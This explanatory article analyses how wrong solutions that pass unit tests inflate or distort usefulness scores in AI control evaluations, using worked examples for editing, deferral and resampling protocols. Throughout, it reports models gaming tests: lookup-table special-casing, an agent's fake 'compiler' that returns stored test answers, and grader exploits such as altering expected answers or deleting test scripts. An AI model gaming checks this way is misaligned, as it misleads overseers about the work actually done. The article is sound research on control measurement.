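# Wrong solutions that pass unit tests, and the usefulness scores of AI control benchmarks

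## How control evaluations score usefulness with unit tests

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to get useful work from an AI system without relying on its good intentions. Redwood Research's *AI Control*, an overview by the group that introduced the field, counts an AI as controlled if it could not cause damage even if its goals were badly at odds with its developers' goals. Researchers check for this with control evaluations, which test the safeguards around a model they treat as possibly hostile. A control evaluation reports one score for safety and one for usefulness. Many control evaluations use programming tasks and score usefulness as the share of tasks on which the finished code passes automatic tests. Code can pass these tests without doing what the task asked, so the score can count failures as successes.

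### Two models and two scores

The safeguards usually involve two models. The untrusted model is stronger, and evaluators have not ruled out that it would deliberately cause harm, though it may be well behaved. The trusted model is weaker, and its developers judge it unlikely to deliberately cause harm. A control protocol is a set of rules for combining the two, sometimes with human reviewers.

Three protocols matter here. In trusted editing, the weaker model revises the stronger model's solution. In resampling, the protocol draws several solutions and keeps one. In deferral, the protocol sends doubtful tasks to the weaker model.

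The safety score comes from an adversarial exercise. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a human red team that controls every untrusted model in the scenario and tries to cause a safety violation, while a blue team designs the protocol meant to prevent one. *Control Evaluations*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, treats the result as the probability that a model trying its hardest to cause harm would succeed. A developer can then set a limit in advance, such as a less than 0.1% chance that data leaks over the whole life of the deployment.

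A developer could achieve safety by never running the untrusted model. The usefulness score measures how much work would be lost that way, but only if the untrusted model is more capable than the trusted one. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) therefore requires that the main tasks in new test settings, meaning the legitimate work, be ones that the most advanced models do reasonably well and weaker models do much worse. Otherwise a protocol could score well by handing everything to the trusted model.

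Researchers normally measure usefulness on runs in which nobody has told the untrusted model to attack. Even without sabotage, an honest model can write a poor solution that counts toward the score as a wrong pass, meaning it passes the tests but does not do what the task asked.

### Reading a tradeoff curve

Most protocols have a setting the developer can adjust. In deferral, it is the threshold for how doubtful a task must look before the weaker, trusted model takes over. If every task meets the threshold, the trusted model works alone, which is safe but not very useful. If no task meets it, the untrusted model works alone. Each setting in between gives a point on the protocol's tradeoff curve, which plots usefulness on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis.

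Points higher and further right are better. When one protocol's curve lies above another's everywhere, the upper protocol gives more safety for any amount of usefulness. When two curves cross, the choice depends on how much risk the developer will accept. A single curve also shows where a small gain in safety starts to require a large loss of usefulness. CeSIA gives the example of raising the share of outputs that humans audit from 0.1% to 1%, which may add little safety but raise costs considerably and slow the system down.

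Developers are likely to act on such comparisons. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* considers two developers, one who takes safety seriously but is in a hurry, and one who will make limited concessions to safety-minded staff. Both choose the measures that remove the most risk relative to what they have to give up. Usefulness is a large part of what they give up, so an error in measuring it could lead a developer to choose the wrong safeguard even if the safety scores were perfect.

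Raw pass rates are hard to compare between evaluations, because some sets of tasks are harder than others. A common remedy is normalised usefulness, which places a protocol on a scale where the trusted model alone is 0 and the untrusted model alone is 1:

normalised usefulness = (P − T) / (U − T)

Normalised usefulness is (P − T) / (U − T), where P is the protocol's pass rate, T is the trusted model's and U is the untrusted model's. Suppose the trusted model passes 40% of the tasks, the untrusted model 80%, and a protocol that combines them 70%. The protocol's normalised usefulness is (70 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 0.75, which means it keeps three quarters of the untrusted model's gain over the trusted model. All three inputs are pass rates, so any of them can include wrong solutions that pass the tests.

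### What a unit test checks

A unit test is a short piece of code that runs other code on a chosen input and compares the result with the answer the test's author expects. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns `True` for leap years in the modern calendar and `False` for all other years. The task comes with three tests.

```python
assert is_leap(2000) == True
assert is_leap(2023) == False
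assert is_leap(2024) == True
```

A general solution applies the calendar rule, under which a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 400, or by 4 but not by 100.

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

A lookup table also passes.

```python
def is_leap(year):
    answers = {2000: True, 2023: False, 2024: True}
    return answers.get(year, False)
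```

The second function contains the three expected answers and returns `False` for every other year. It is wrong about 2028, 2032 and most other leap years. Both functions pass all three tests, so they would count equally toward a usefulness score.

Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare models, mostly work this way. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used one, gives the model real bug reports from popular Python projects. It accepts a solution if the tests that used to fail now pass and no other test breaks. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *TestJack* that nearly all coding benchmarks use a set of tests fixed at publication and count a task as solved if the solution passes them.

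Control evaluations use unit tests for practical reasons. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes grading by program as fast, cheap, objective and reproducible. It calls human graders the gold standard for quality, but they are slow and expensive. A language model can also grade solutions, though its verdicts may vary from run to run and people have to check them for accuracy. Tests are especially useful in control evaluations because each point on a tradeoff curve requires a separate run through the tasks. Ten settings on 500 tasks require 5,000 verdicts, before any runs are repeated to average out chance.

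Unit tests usually check only part of what a task requires. Yao and colleagues describe this gap with three nested sets of behaviour. The innermost set contains the behaviours the tests check, and the next contains everything the task requires. The outermost contains everything done by the reference solution, which the benchmark's builders know to be correct, including incidental choices that the task left open. Passing guarantees only that the code behaves correctly where the tests check it, so a wrong solution that passes must fail at some required behaviour the tests don't check.

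Tests can also produce wrong fails, rejecting correct solutions because they require one of the incidental choices. Anthropic mentions tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks, that required a script but didn't specify where to save it, although the tests checked only one location. Wrong fails lower the score, but they can't be relied on to cancel out the wrong passes, and they may even cause some. In *EvilGenie*, a benchmark for catching models that cheat on programming problems, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. For some of these, a model had essentially no way to pass except by copying the expected answers or changing the tests, and models did cheat much more often on the flawed problems.

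### Visible and held-out tests

The model can read or run visible tests while it works. It never sees held-out tests, which the evaluators run only for scoring. If the three leap-year tests are visible, the lookup table will pass them but fail a held-out test for 2028.

How much held-out tests reveal depends on where they come from. Gabor and colleagues set aside a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and did not tell the models that these existed. A random sample like this is good at exposing memorised answers, but if nobody wrote a test for a certain case, the held-out tests will miss it too. For *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) instead wrote visible tests that exercise each feature of a program separately and held-out tests that combine the same features as a real user would. For a database program, the visible tests might try joining tables, grouping rows and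 filtering groups one at a time, while a single held-out query does all three. The held-out tests add no new requirements, so a program that meets the specification should pass both sets.

### Three kinds of wrong pass

A shallow solution is an attempt at the real task that misses cases the tests do not cover. In the leap-year example, a programmer who remembered only the first part of the rule might write `year % 4 == 0`, which passes all three tests but gives the wrong answer for 1900. Yao and colleagues show a less obvious example from DeepSWE, a recent benchmark whose builders set out to avoid weak tests. The task was to add support for assigning values to parts of a list in a programming language, including in reverse order. The model's code copied the values across one by one, which works unless the list is being assigned to its own reverse. It then overwrites values it still has to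 read, so the list 1, 2, 3 becomes 1, 2, 1. The benchmark's tests missed this because they only assigned one list to a separate list.

Special-casing is code written to give the right answer on the tested inputs without solving the general problem. The simplest form is a lookup table. When Zhao and colleagues asked coding agents to build large programs, one agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up stored results for the test inputs instead of translating any valid program. Other special-casing is harder to spot, since the code may branch on the name of a test file or on a setting that only the tests use.

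In a grader exploit, the model passes by changing or misusing the tests or the scoring program, so its solution hardly matters. The model might alter an expected answer, for instance, or skip the failing tests. But a model that interferes with the test files may still have solved the task correctly. Gabor and colleagues saw Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, delete the test script in several runs after its correct solution had already passed. The deletion looked like routine cleanup.

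Different held-out tests catch different wrong solutions. A test for 1900 catches the shallow `year % 4 == 0` but misses the lookup table, because the table's default answer happens to be right for that year. A test for 2028 catches the lookup table but misses `year % 4 == 0`.

Only special-casing and grader exploits are reward hacking, the usual name for earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the scoring. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls it a leading concern among evaluation developers. Terms for the two behaviors vary. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), class both as "grader gaming". *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls special-casing "visible-test overfitting" and grader exploits "test-oracle tampering".

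The boundary between reward hacking and shallow solutions is less clear. Gabor and colleagues describe programs that work through small inputs properly but return a fixed answer, such as 0, for all large ones. They call this misaligned behaviour but not reward hacking, since it might be the best a model could do on a problem it failed to solve. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking as the difference between a program's pass rates on visible and held-out tests, but an honest program with shallow faults also shows such a difference. One study's reward hacking rate may therefore include solutions that would count as ordinary errors in another.

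A wrong solution that passes the unit tests adds one full task to the usefulness score, whether the model used a lookup table to cheat or made an honest mistake. The evaluator wants to know whether the code fixes the problem, but, as CAISI points out, the grader may record only that the unit tests passed. NIST, the standards agency to which CAISI belongs, argues that the validity of a measurement depends on what the evaluator intended, regardless of what the model understood. Motive matters for other reasons, mainly because a model that cheats on purpose may respond differently to new tests than one that makes mistakes.

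The size of the error depends on the wrong-pass rate, *f*, which is the chance that an incorrect solution passes the tests. It is easy to confuse with the share of passing solutions that are wrong. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and solves 60 correctly, and 10 of its 40 incorrect solutions pass anyway. Then *f* is 10 out of 40, or 25%. If the tests reject no correct solution, 70 solutions pass, and 10 of them, or about 14%, are wrong. Studies that re-examine passing solutions usually report this second kind of figure, such as the 34.4% that Yao and colleagues found across five benchmarks. Calculating *f* from it also requires knowing how many incorrect solutions failed the tests.

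## How wrong passes change a usefulness score

A usefulness score depends on how often the model solves tasks and on how reliable the tests are. Let *c* be the true success rate, the share of tasks the model solves correctly. Let *s* be the chance that a correct solution passes the tests, and *f*, as before, the chance that an incorrect one passes.

A task adds to the score if the model solves it and the solution passes, which happens on a share *sc* of the tasks. It also adds to the score if the model gets it wrong and the solution passes anyway, which happens on a share *f*(1 − *c*). The measured score *U* is the sum. (From here on, *U* stands for the score of any model or protocol, not only the untrusted model's.)

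U = sc + f(1 − c)

Collecting the terms that contain *c* gives the same formula in a more useful form.

U = f + (s − f)c

The score ranges from *f*, for a model that solves nothing, to *s*, for a model that solves everything. It rises linearly with the share of tasks the model really solves, so any improvement in that share raises the score by *s* − *f* times the improvement. If *s* is 95% and *f* is 25%, a model that improves by 10 points gains only 7 points of score.

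In the earlier example, where *c* was 60%, *f* was 25% and *s* was 100%, the formula gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60, or 70%. If the tests also rejected one in twenty correct solutions, the score would be 67%, with 57 percentage points from correct solutions and 10 from wrong ones.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives real figures for HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. The paper used a much larger set of tests to find which passing solutions were wrong, and put *f* at 25% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Its other figures imply that the model correctly solved about 56% of the problems, so the formula gives a score of about 67%.

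Rogan and Gladen used the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, call it the "classical misclassification relationship" and apply it to language models that grade answers. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, applies it to unit tests.

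Imperfect tests can make a score too high or too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the score is too high when *c* is below *f* / (*f* + 1 − *s*) and too low when *c* is above it. With an *f* of 30% and an *s* of 90%, this threshold is a true success rate of 75%. The score is guaranteed not to be too low only when the tests accept every correct solution.

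Real tests do reject correct work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents that revive old software, lists 28 defects in its own tests, of which 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted incorrect work. These figures count defects rather than solutions, so they can't be used to calculate *s* or *f*. They may also understate wrong passes, since people have more reason to look for a fault in a test when a solution fails it.

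### When the error cancels

A developer choosing between protocols might argue that the level of the score hardly matters, because if wrong passes raise every protocol's score equally, the best protocol still ranks first. Iyengar makes this argument about a program that chooses how to divide computing time between generating solutions and checking them. On a set of maths problems, the program's largest forecasting error among the options averaged 11.1 points, but the option it chose was only 0.54 points worse than the best one, because most of the error was common to all the options.

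The algebra supports the reply if *s* and *f* are the same for every model and protocol, because *U* is then the same straight-line function of *c* for all of them. Subtracting one score from another cancels the constant term *f* and leaves the true difference multiplied by *s* − *f*. Normalised usefulness divides one such difference by another, so *s* − *f* cancels too.

(U of protocol − U of trusted) / (U of untrusted − U of trusted) = (c of protocol − c of trusted) / (c of untrusted − c of trusted)

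Normalised usefulness is then exactly right, however bad the tests are, as long as *s* is greater than *f*. If the untrusted model solves 60 of 100 tasks, the trusted model 30 and a protocol 45, the protocol's true normalised usefulness is 0.5. With an *f* of 20% for all three and no wrong fails, they gain 8, 14 and 11 wrong passes, so their scores are 68, 44 and 56. The measured normalised usefulness is (56 − 44) / (68 − 44), which is also 0.5. The errors cancel in the same way in "performance gap recovered", a measure of the same form that *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses for strong models trained by weaker ones.

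Tradeoff curves also keep their shape. The usefulness axis shifts and shrinks, but the curves stay in the same order, and any that cross still cross at the same level of safety.

The effect of wrong passes does not cancel out in the absolute score or in the raw gap between the two models. A developer needs the absolute score to decide whether a deployment is worth its cost at all, and in the example the untrusted model scores 68 but solves only 60 tasks. The raw gap shrinks from 30 tasks to 24 because the weaker model has more incorrect solutions, so it gets more wrong passes at the same *f*.

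Epidemiologists know this shrinkage as an effect of non-differential misclassification, which means that errors are equally likely in the groups they compare. *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, from the European Food Safety Authority, notes that, with some exceptions, such misclassification pulls a measured effect towards zero. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* describes two case studies in which errors in sorting patients into responders and non-responders made medical treatments look weaker than they were. A smaller gap is also harder to tell from chance, so an evaluator needs about 1.6 times as many tasks to detect a gap of 24 as reliably as one of 30.

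Two models with equal *f* can differ in the share of their passes that are wrong. In the example, 8 of the untrusted model's 68 passes are wrong (12%), compared with 14 of the trusted model's 44 (32%). Papers use "false-positive rate" for both *f* and this share. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) uses it for the share of passes that are wrong, reporting a rate of 1.85% because 4 of 216 passing patches turned out to be wrong.

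### Why the rates might differ

For a single model on a single set of tasks, the formula is true by definition, because *s* is the share of the model's correct solutions that passed and *f* is the share of its incorrect solutions that passed. Applying the same *s* and *f* to a second model assumes that its correct and incorrect solutions pass at the same rates.

The assumption would be safe if test errors were random. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, separates random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the solution. The gaps in a set of unit tests are mostly systematic. For example, the leap-year tests always accept `year % 4 == 0` and always reject a function that returns `True` for every year. So *f* depends on both the tests and the mistakes a model tends to make.

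Two honest models can therefore have different values of *f* on the same tests. Suppose that 20 of 100 tasks have tests so weak that anything passes, while the tests for the other 80 catch every mistake. A trusted model that gets 70 tasks wrong, 14 of them among the weak 20, has an *f* of 20%. An untrusted model that gets 40 tasks wrong, 16 of them among the weak 20, has an *f* of 40%. Special-casing and grader exploits can widen this difference, because a model that uses them more often gets more of its wrong solutions past the tests. Across 17 real models, Iyengar's estimates of *f* on HumanEval range from 1.5% to 31%.

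### What unequal rates do to a comparison

In this invented example, the untrusted model again solves 60 of 100 tasks and the trusted model solves 30, and the tests accept every correct solution. In the base case, 20 of the untrusted model's incorrect solutions pass and 5 of the trusted model's do, so *f* is 50% for the untrusted model and about 7% for the trusted model. In the reversed case, 5 of the untrusted model's incorrect solutions pass and 15 of the trusted model's do.

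| | Untrusted model | Trusted model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks truly solved | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Score in the base case | 60 + 20 = 80 | 30 + 5 = 35 | 45 |
| Score with *f* at 20% for both | 60 + 8 = 68 | 30 + 14 = 44 | 24 |
| Score in the reversed case | 60 + 5 = 65 | 30 + 15 = 45 | 20 |

In the base case, the safe choice of running only the trusted model seems to lose 45 of every 100 tasks, although it really loses 30. A developer in a hurry might reject it for that reason. In the reversed case, it seems to lose only 20, and the developer might accept it even though the real loss of useful work is 30 tasks.

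If every correct solution passes, the gap between two models' scores equals the true gap plus the difference in their numbers of wrong passes. If each model had ten wrong passes, their scores would still differ by the true gap of 30, even though *f* would be 25% for one and 14% for the other.

Normalised usefulness also depends on the protocol's own wrong passes. In the base case, a protocol that solves 45 tasks is halfway between the two models. If 5 of its incorrect solutions also pass, it scores 50, and its normalised usefulness is (50 − 35) / (80 − 35), or 0.33. If 20 pass, it scores 65 and its normalised usefulness rises to 0.67, even though it still solves 45 tasks.

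A large enough difference in wrong passes reverses a ranking. In the reversed case, the trusted model would need 36 of its 70 incorrect solutions, more than half, to pass the tests before it overtook the untrusted model. A smaller difference is enough when the true scores are close. If one protocol truly solves three more tasks than another, four extra wrong passes would put the weaker protocol ahead.

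*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal in real data, though with language models as graders instead of unit tests. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from a standard exam benchmark. Gemma was truly ahead by 4.8 points, but one grader put it 12.7 points behind and another 11.5. Both graders were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. For the first grader, *s* − *f* was about 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Sampling error does not explain the reversal, because the 95% confidence intervals for both measured gaps lay entirely on the wrong side of zero.

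### Three ways to count a wrong pass

The analysis so far assumes that a wrong solution that passes the tests is worth nothing, so counting it as a success is a measurement error. But the solution may also do harm, for instance if a faulty patch goes into a product and someone has to find and undo the damage. An evaluator can count a wrong pass as a success, as useless or as harmful. One formula covers all three options, where *V* is the value of the work and *k* is the penalty for each wrong pass, in units of the value of one correct solution.

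V = sc − kf(1 − c)

Setting *k* to −1 counts a wrong pass as a success and gives the ordinary score *U*, which is right only if the sole aim is to pass the tests. Setting *k* to 0 counts a wrong pass as useless, which suits settings where somebody will notice the fault before it matters. A positive *k* counts a wrong pass as harmful. Stroebl and colleagues use a positive *k*, giving 1 for a correct passing solution, 0 if no solution passes, and a penalty for a wrong pass.

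The choice of *k* can matter more than the measurement error itself. The table applies it to both cases.

| How a wrong pass counts | Base case: untrusted, trusted | Gap | Reversed case: untrusted, trusted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (*k* = −1) | 80, 35 | 45 | 65, 45 | 20 |
| Useless (*k* = 0) | 60, 30 | 30 | 60, 30 | 30 |
| Harm (*k* = 1) | 40, 25 | 15 | 55, 15 | 40 |
| Harm (*k* = 2) | 20, 20 | 0 | 50, 0 | 50 |
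| Harm (*k* = 4) | −20, 10 | −30 | 40, −30 | 70 |

In the base case, the untrusted model's usefulness advantage disappears at a penalty of 2. Above that, the trusted model is both safer and more useful, so a control protocol has no extra usefulness to preserve. Normalised usefulness also stops being meaningful at a penalty of 2, where its denominator is zero. At higher penalties, the untrusted model still defines the top of the scale but is less useful than the trusted model.

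One way to choose *k* is to ask how sure a developer would need to be before accepting a solution. A solution with probability *p* of being correct has an expected value of *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above *k* / (*k* + 1). *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), an evaluation of systems that look up information to answer questions, sets *k* at 4, so an answer is worth giving only at 80% confidence or more. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) start from the required confidence *t* and derive a penalty of *t* / (1 − *t*), which is 1 at 50% and 9 at 90%. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* explains a similar measure in medicine called net benefit, which subtracts false alarms from correct detections, giving false alarms a weight set by the probability at which a doctor would decide to treat.

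In the base case, 75% of the untrusted model's passing solutions and 86% of the trusted model's are correct. Accepting every passing solution is therefore worthwhile as long as the penalty is no more than 3 for the untrusted model and 6 for the trusted one.

Under an ordinary pass rate, a protocol gains nothing by withholding a doubtful solution, because a failed attempt and no attempt both score zero. Kalai and colleagues list SWE-bench as a benchmark with this property and suggest adding a stated confidence level to it. With a positive *k*, a protocol can raise its score by withholding solutions that are probably wrong.

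A penalty also counts an honest model's accidental bugs, which control evaluations otherwise leave out because the safety score covers only deliberate damage. The formula for *V* penalises only wrong solutions that pass the tests, on the assumption that the developer discards those that fail. In a deployment without comparable tests, more wrong solutions would get through, and the penalty would have to cover those too.

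The right value of *k* depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match the penalty to real-world harm and prefer to state an explicit threshold, even a somewhat arbitrary one. Stroebl and colleagues tried values of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 without settling on one, though they expect the value to be well above 1 where a bug could become a security vulnerability. When they modelled a penalty of 10 on HumanEval, almost every model did best by not attempting any problems.

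## What the error does to editing, resampling and deferral

A control protocol replaces some of the untrusted model's solutions, which can change both the number of correct solutions and the number of wrong passes. The usefulness score does not distinguish between the two changes. The base case shows how large the resulting error can be. The untrusted model's 100 solutions include 60 correct ones, 20 wrong passes and 20 that fail the tests, while the trusted model alone produces 30 correct solutions and 5 wrong passes. This example and those below use invented numbers and assume that the tests accept every correct solution, so a score is the number of correct solutions plus the number of wrong passes.

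### Editing

Suppose the trusted model edits every solution and breaks 4 of the 60 correct ones, which then fail the tests. Of the 20 wrong solutions that passed, it fixes 3, makes 9 fail and leaves 8 wrong but still passing. The solutions that already failed still fail.

| Before editing | Correct afterwards | Wrong passes afterwards | Failures afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 correct solutions | 56 | 0 | 4 |
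| 20 wrong passes | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| 20 failures | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 59 | 8 | 33 |

The score falls from 80 to 67, but true usefulness only falls from 60 to 59. A developer willing to give up ten tasks in every hundred for safety would reject this protocol, although it gives up only one. Comparing test results before and after editing would not reveal the mistake. The developer would see that 13 solutions that used to pass now fail, but not that 9 of these were wrong all along. The developer would also miss the 3 repairs, because those solutions passed both times.

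An edit can lower the score even when it improves the code. Suppose the trusted model replaces the leap-year lookup table with `year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0`. The new function gives wrong answers only for years divisible by 400, while the table gave them for nearly every leap year. But one of the three tests checks the year 2000, so the table passes and the better function fails.

The closest real case is in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote solutions to 116 competitive programming problems, and a weaker model, OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5, revised the solutions without running them. The number that passed fell from 106 to 96, because the revisions made 13 passing programs fail and only 3 failing ones pass. The test results don't show how many of the 13 were correct beforehand. At least some probably were, since the paper describes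 a case in which GPT-5.5 replaced a sound method for computing medians with a faulty one.

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) has data that separate damage to correct code from damage to wrong passes. Six models reviewed short Python and Java programs and proposed a fix for each one they rejected. They proposed 406 edits to programs that had passed their tests, and 71 of the edited versions failed or did not run. Farrag then searched for inputs that would expose faults in the original programs, and found that 285 of the edits were to wrong passes. Of those edited versions, 36 (13%) failed or did not run, compared with 35 (29%) of the 121 whose originals had no proven fault.

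By this measure, the example overstates how many wrong passes turn into failures, at 9 of 20. But many of the faults Farrag found appear only on unusual inputs, such as very large integers, and an editor can fix those without changing the rest of the program. A lookup table has to be replaced completely, so there are more ways for the edit to fail.

The example may also include too few repairs. Farrag examined 82 cases in which the edited program and the original gave different outputs for some input. The task allowed that input in 64 of these cases, and the task's written requirements supported the edited program in 57 of them and the original in two. The originals had already passed the tests, so these improvements could not raise the pass rate.

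But those models had already decided that something was wrong. An editor won't repair a solution if it sees no fault in it, and weaker models tend to accept what a stronger one has written. Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, tested 48 cases in which a weaker model revised a stronger one's answers to problems in maths, general knowledge, coding and reasoning. Accuracy fell by 1.6 points on average, and in 22 cases it was significantly lower than the stronger model's accuracy alone. In one coding case, it fell by 12.0 points. On questions that only the weaker model had answered correctly alone, the final answer was right just 17% of the time. An editor like this would leave most wrong solutions that pass the tests in place, so the score would overstate the usefulness lost to editing by less than in the example.

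### Editors that add wrong passes

The example assumes that every solution the trusted model breaks will fail the tests. But a broken solution may still pass, and the editor's attempt to fix a failing solution may produce one that is still wrong but passes.

Suppose the editor does everything in the first example, except that the 4 solutions it breaks still pass and it also turns 11 of the 20 failures into wrong passes. True usefulness is still 59, but with 23 wrong passes instead of 8, the score is 82. Editing now appears to gain two tasks when it really loses one. The errors cancel when the editor adds as many wrong passes as it removes, which in this example is 12.

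*From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025), a study of how well language models repair software, describes such an edit to a program that decodes position messages from a device. The correct fix was a single check that enough data remained before the program read a status field. The model added six checks, one of which made the program skip the time field in certain incomplete messages. The program then read part of the time as the status and produced a wrong position record. The edited program passed because no test covered an incomplete message.

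Weak tests can also hide damage to code that used to work. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), a model revised its own solutions to programming problems. The revisions broke 1.2% of cases when judged by the public tests, but 5.0% when judged by the private tests.

Farrag's results for buggy programs are similar. MBPP is a set of short Python exercises, some with just three tests in the original benchmark. On tasks with only the original tests, 98.0% of the proposed repairs passed. On tasks with a stronger set of tests, 68.0% passed. The two figures come from different tasks, so weak tests may not explain the whole difference. To know whether editing adds or removes wrong passes, an evaluator therefore has to check the edited solutions as well as the originals.

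### Deferral

Suppose a protocol gives 20 of the 100 tasks, chosen at random, to the trusted model. On average, the untrusted model's solutions to those 20 include 12 correct solutions, 4 wrong passes and 4 failures. At its usual rates, the trusted model solves 6 of the 20 and gets a wrong pass on 1. The full set then has 54 correct solutions and 17 wrong passes, for a score of 71.

Suppose the protocol instead hands over the 20 tasks on which the untrusted model's code looks odd. Special-cased code often looks odd, so the untrusted model has wrong passes on 15 of these tasks and correct solutions on only 5. The tasks are also harder than average, and the trusted model solves 4 of them and gets a wrong pass on 1. The protocol ends up with 59 correct solutions and 6 wrong passes, for a score of 65.

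| | Score | Tasks truly solved |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted model alone | 80 | 60 |
| Random deferral | 71 | 54 |
| Deferral of odd-looking code | 65 | 59 |

The benchmark ranks the two protocols in the wrong order. Deferring tasks at random scores 6 points higher than choosing them by looking at the code, but it solves 5 fewer tasks.

The error also changes the shape of the tradeoff curve. Deferring the 20 oddest-looking solutions lowers the score by 15 points but loses only one correct solution. If the next 20 are an average sample of what remains, deferring them lowers either measure by between 7 and 8 points. The measured curve therefore shows the first deferrals reducing usefulness the most, when they hardly reduce it at all. A developer reading it might set the threshold so that the protocol hardly ever defers.

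The trusted model probably does worse than usual on the odd-looking tasks, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the rates at which two models from different companies solved each problem in a set of maths problems.

It is less certain whether anything can pick out wrong passes this well. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, asked three Claude models to review 90 patches for Django, a Python web framework. All had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, but 55 were classed as wrong after stronger tests and a later check of the labels. Each model worked at three levels of effort and could run code. Depending on the model and the level, the reviewers accepted 45–78% of the wrong patches and rejected 6–20% of the correct ones.

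At medium effort, Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the three, rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches and 2 of the 35 correct ones. At these rates, it would reject about 14 passing solutions in the base case, 10 or 11 of them wrong passes. If the protocol deferred those tasks, and the trusted model solved a fifth of them and got wrong passes on a twentieth, the score would be about 70 and true usefulness about 59. Randomly deferring the same number of tasks would give a score of about 74 and a true usefulness of 56, so the benchmark would still rank random deferral higher even though it is less useful.

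The reversal disappears when the reviewer is less accurate. At medium effort, Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the three, rejected 36% of the wrong patches and 20% of the correct ones. By the same calculation, deferral based on its verdicts scores about 66 and has a true usefulness of 52. Random deferral scores 71 and has a true usefulness of 54, so the benchmark would rank the two methods correctly.

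These reviewers may be better than the figures suggest, because some of the wrong patches they accepted may have been acceptable. Shen and colleagues found that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the task may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports worse results. Ten models each reviewed 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong. The lenient reviewers accepted 77–95% of the wrong ones, and the strict reviewers rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. Deferral based on such verdicts would be close to random and unlikely to reverse a ranking.

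Errors in the tests can also make a careful reviewer look too strict. When Farrag judged correctness mainly by tests, the six models appeared to reject 16.0% of correct programs. The figure fell to 5.9% after Farrag corrected the labels, largely by removing programs with proven faults. The search for faults concentrated on rejected programs, so the second figure probably understates how often the models reject correct programs. Still, many rejections that looked like mistakes were right.

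The direction of the error depends on what triggers the deferral. *Escalate on Failure* (2026) describes a system designed to reach a passing solution quickly, in which a later stage takes over only when an earlier one has failed a test. A protocol with this rule would never defer a wrong pass if it used the same tests as the evaluator. In the base case it would defer the 20 failures. If the trusted model solved 4 of those and got a wrong pass on 1, the score would rise from 80 to 85 and true usefulness from 60 to 64. The 20 original wrong passes would remain, bringing the total to 21.

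### Resampling

Suppose a resampling protocol draws two solutions to each task from the untrusted model. Each solution has a 60% chance of being correct, a 20% chance of being a wrong pass and a 20% chance of failing. Suppose also that every wrong pass is special-cased and that the protocol can recognise this. It prefers code that is not special-cased and otherwise picks at random, without running the tests.

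The protocol keeps a special-cased solution only if both draws are special-cased, which happens on 4% of the tasks (0.2 × 0.2). On the other 96% it keeps a genuine attempt, and three quarters of those are correct, so it solves 72 tasks and has 4 wrong passes. The score falls from 80 to 76, while true usefulness rises from 60 to 72.

Another protocol could draw the same two solutions and keep the first that passes the tests. At least one of the two passes on 96% of the tasks, and three quarters of the kept solutions are correct. This protocol also solves 72 tasks, but it has 24 wrong passes and scores 96. The two protocols do the same amount of useful work, so the 20-point difference in their scores comes entirely from wrong passes.

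Both calculations assume that the two draws are independent and that every task is equally difficult. But a model that special-cases a task once may well do so again. If it special-cased the same 20 tasks every time and its other results did not change, the preference would leave the score at 80 and true usefulness at 60.

Iyengar shows that repeated attempts at a problem can be far from independent. One small model solved 128 maths problems at an average rate of 27% per attempt. If the problems had been equally hard, it would have solved 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. Its measured solve rates on the individual problems imply 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of them.

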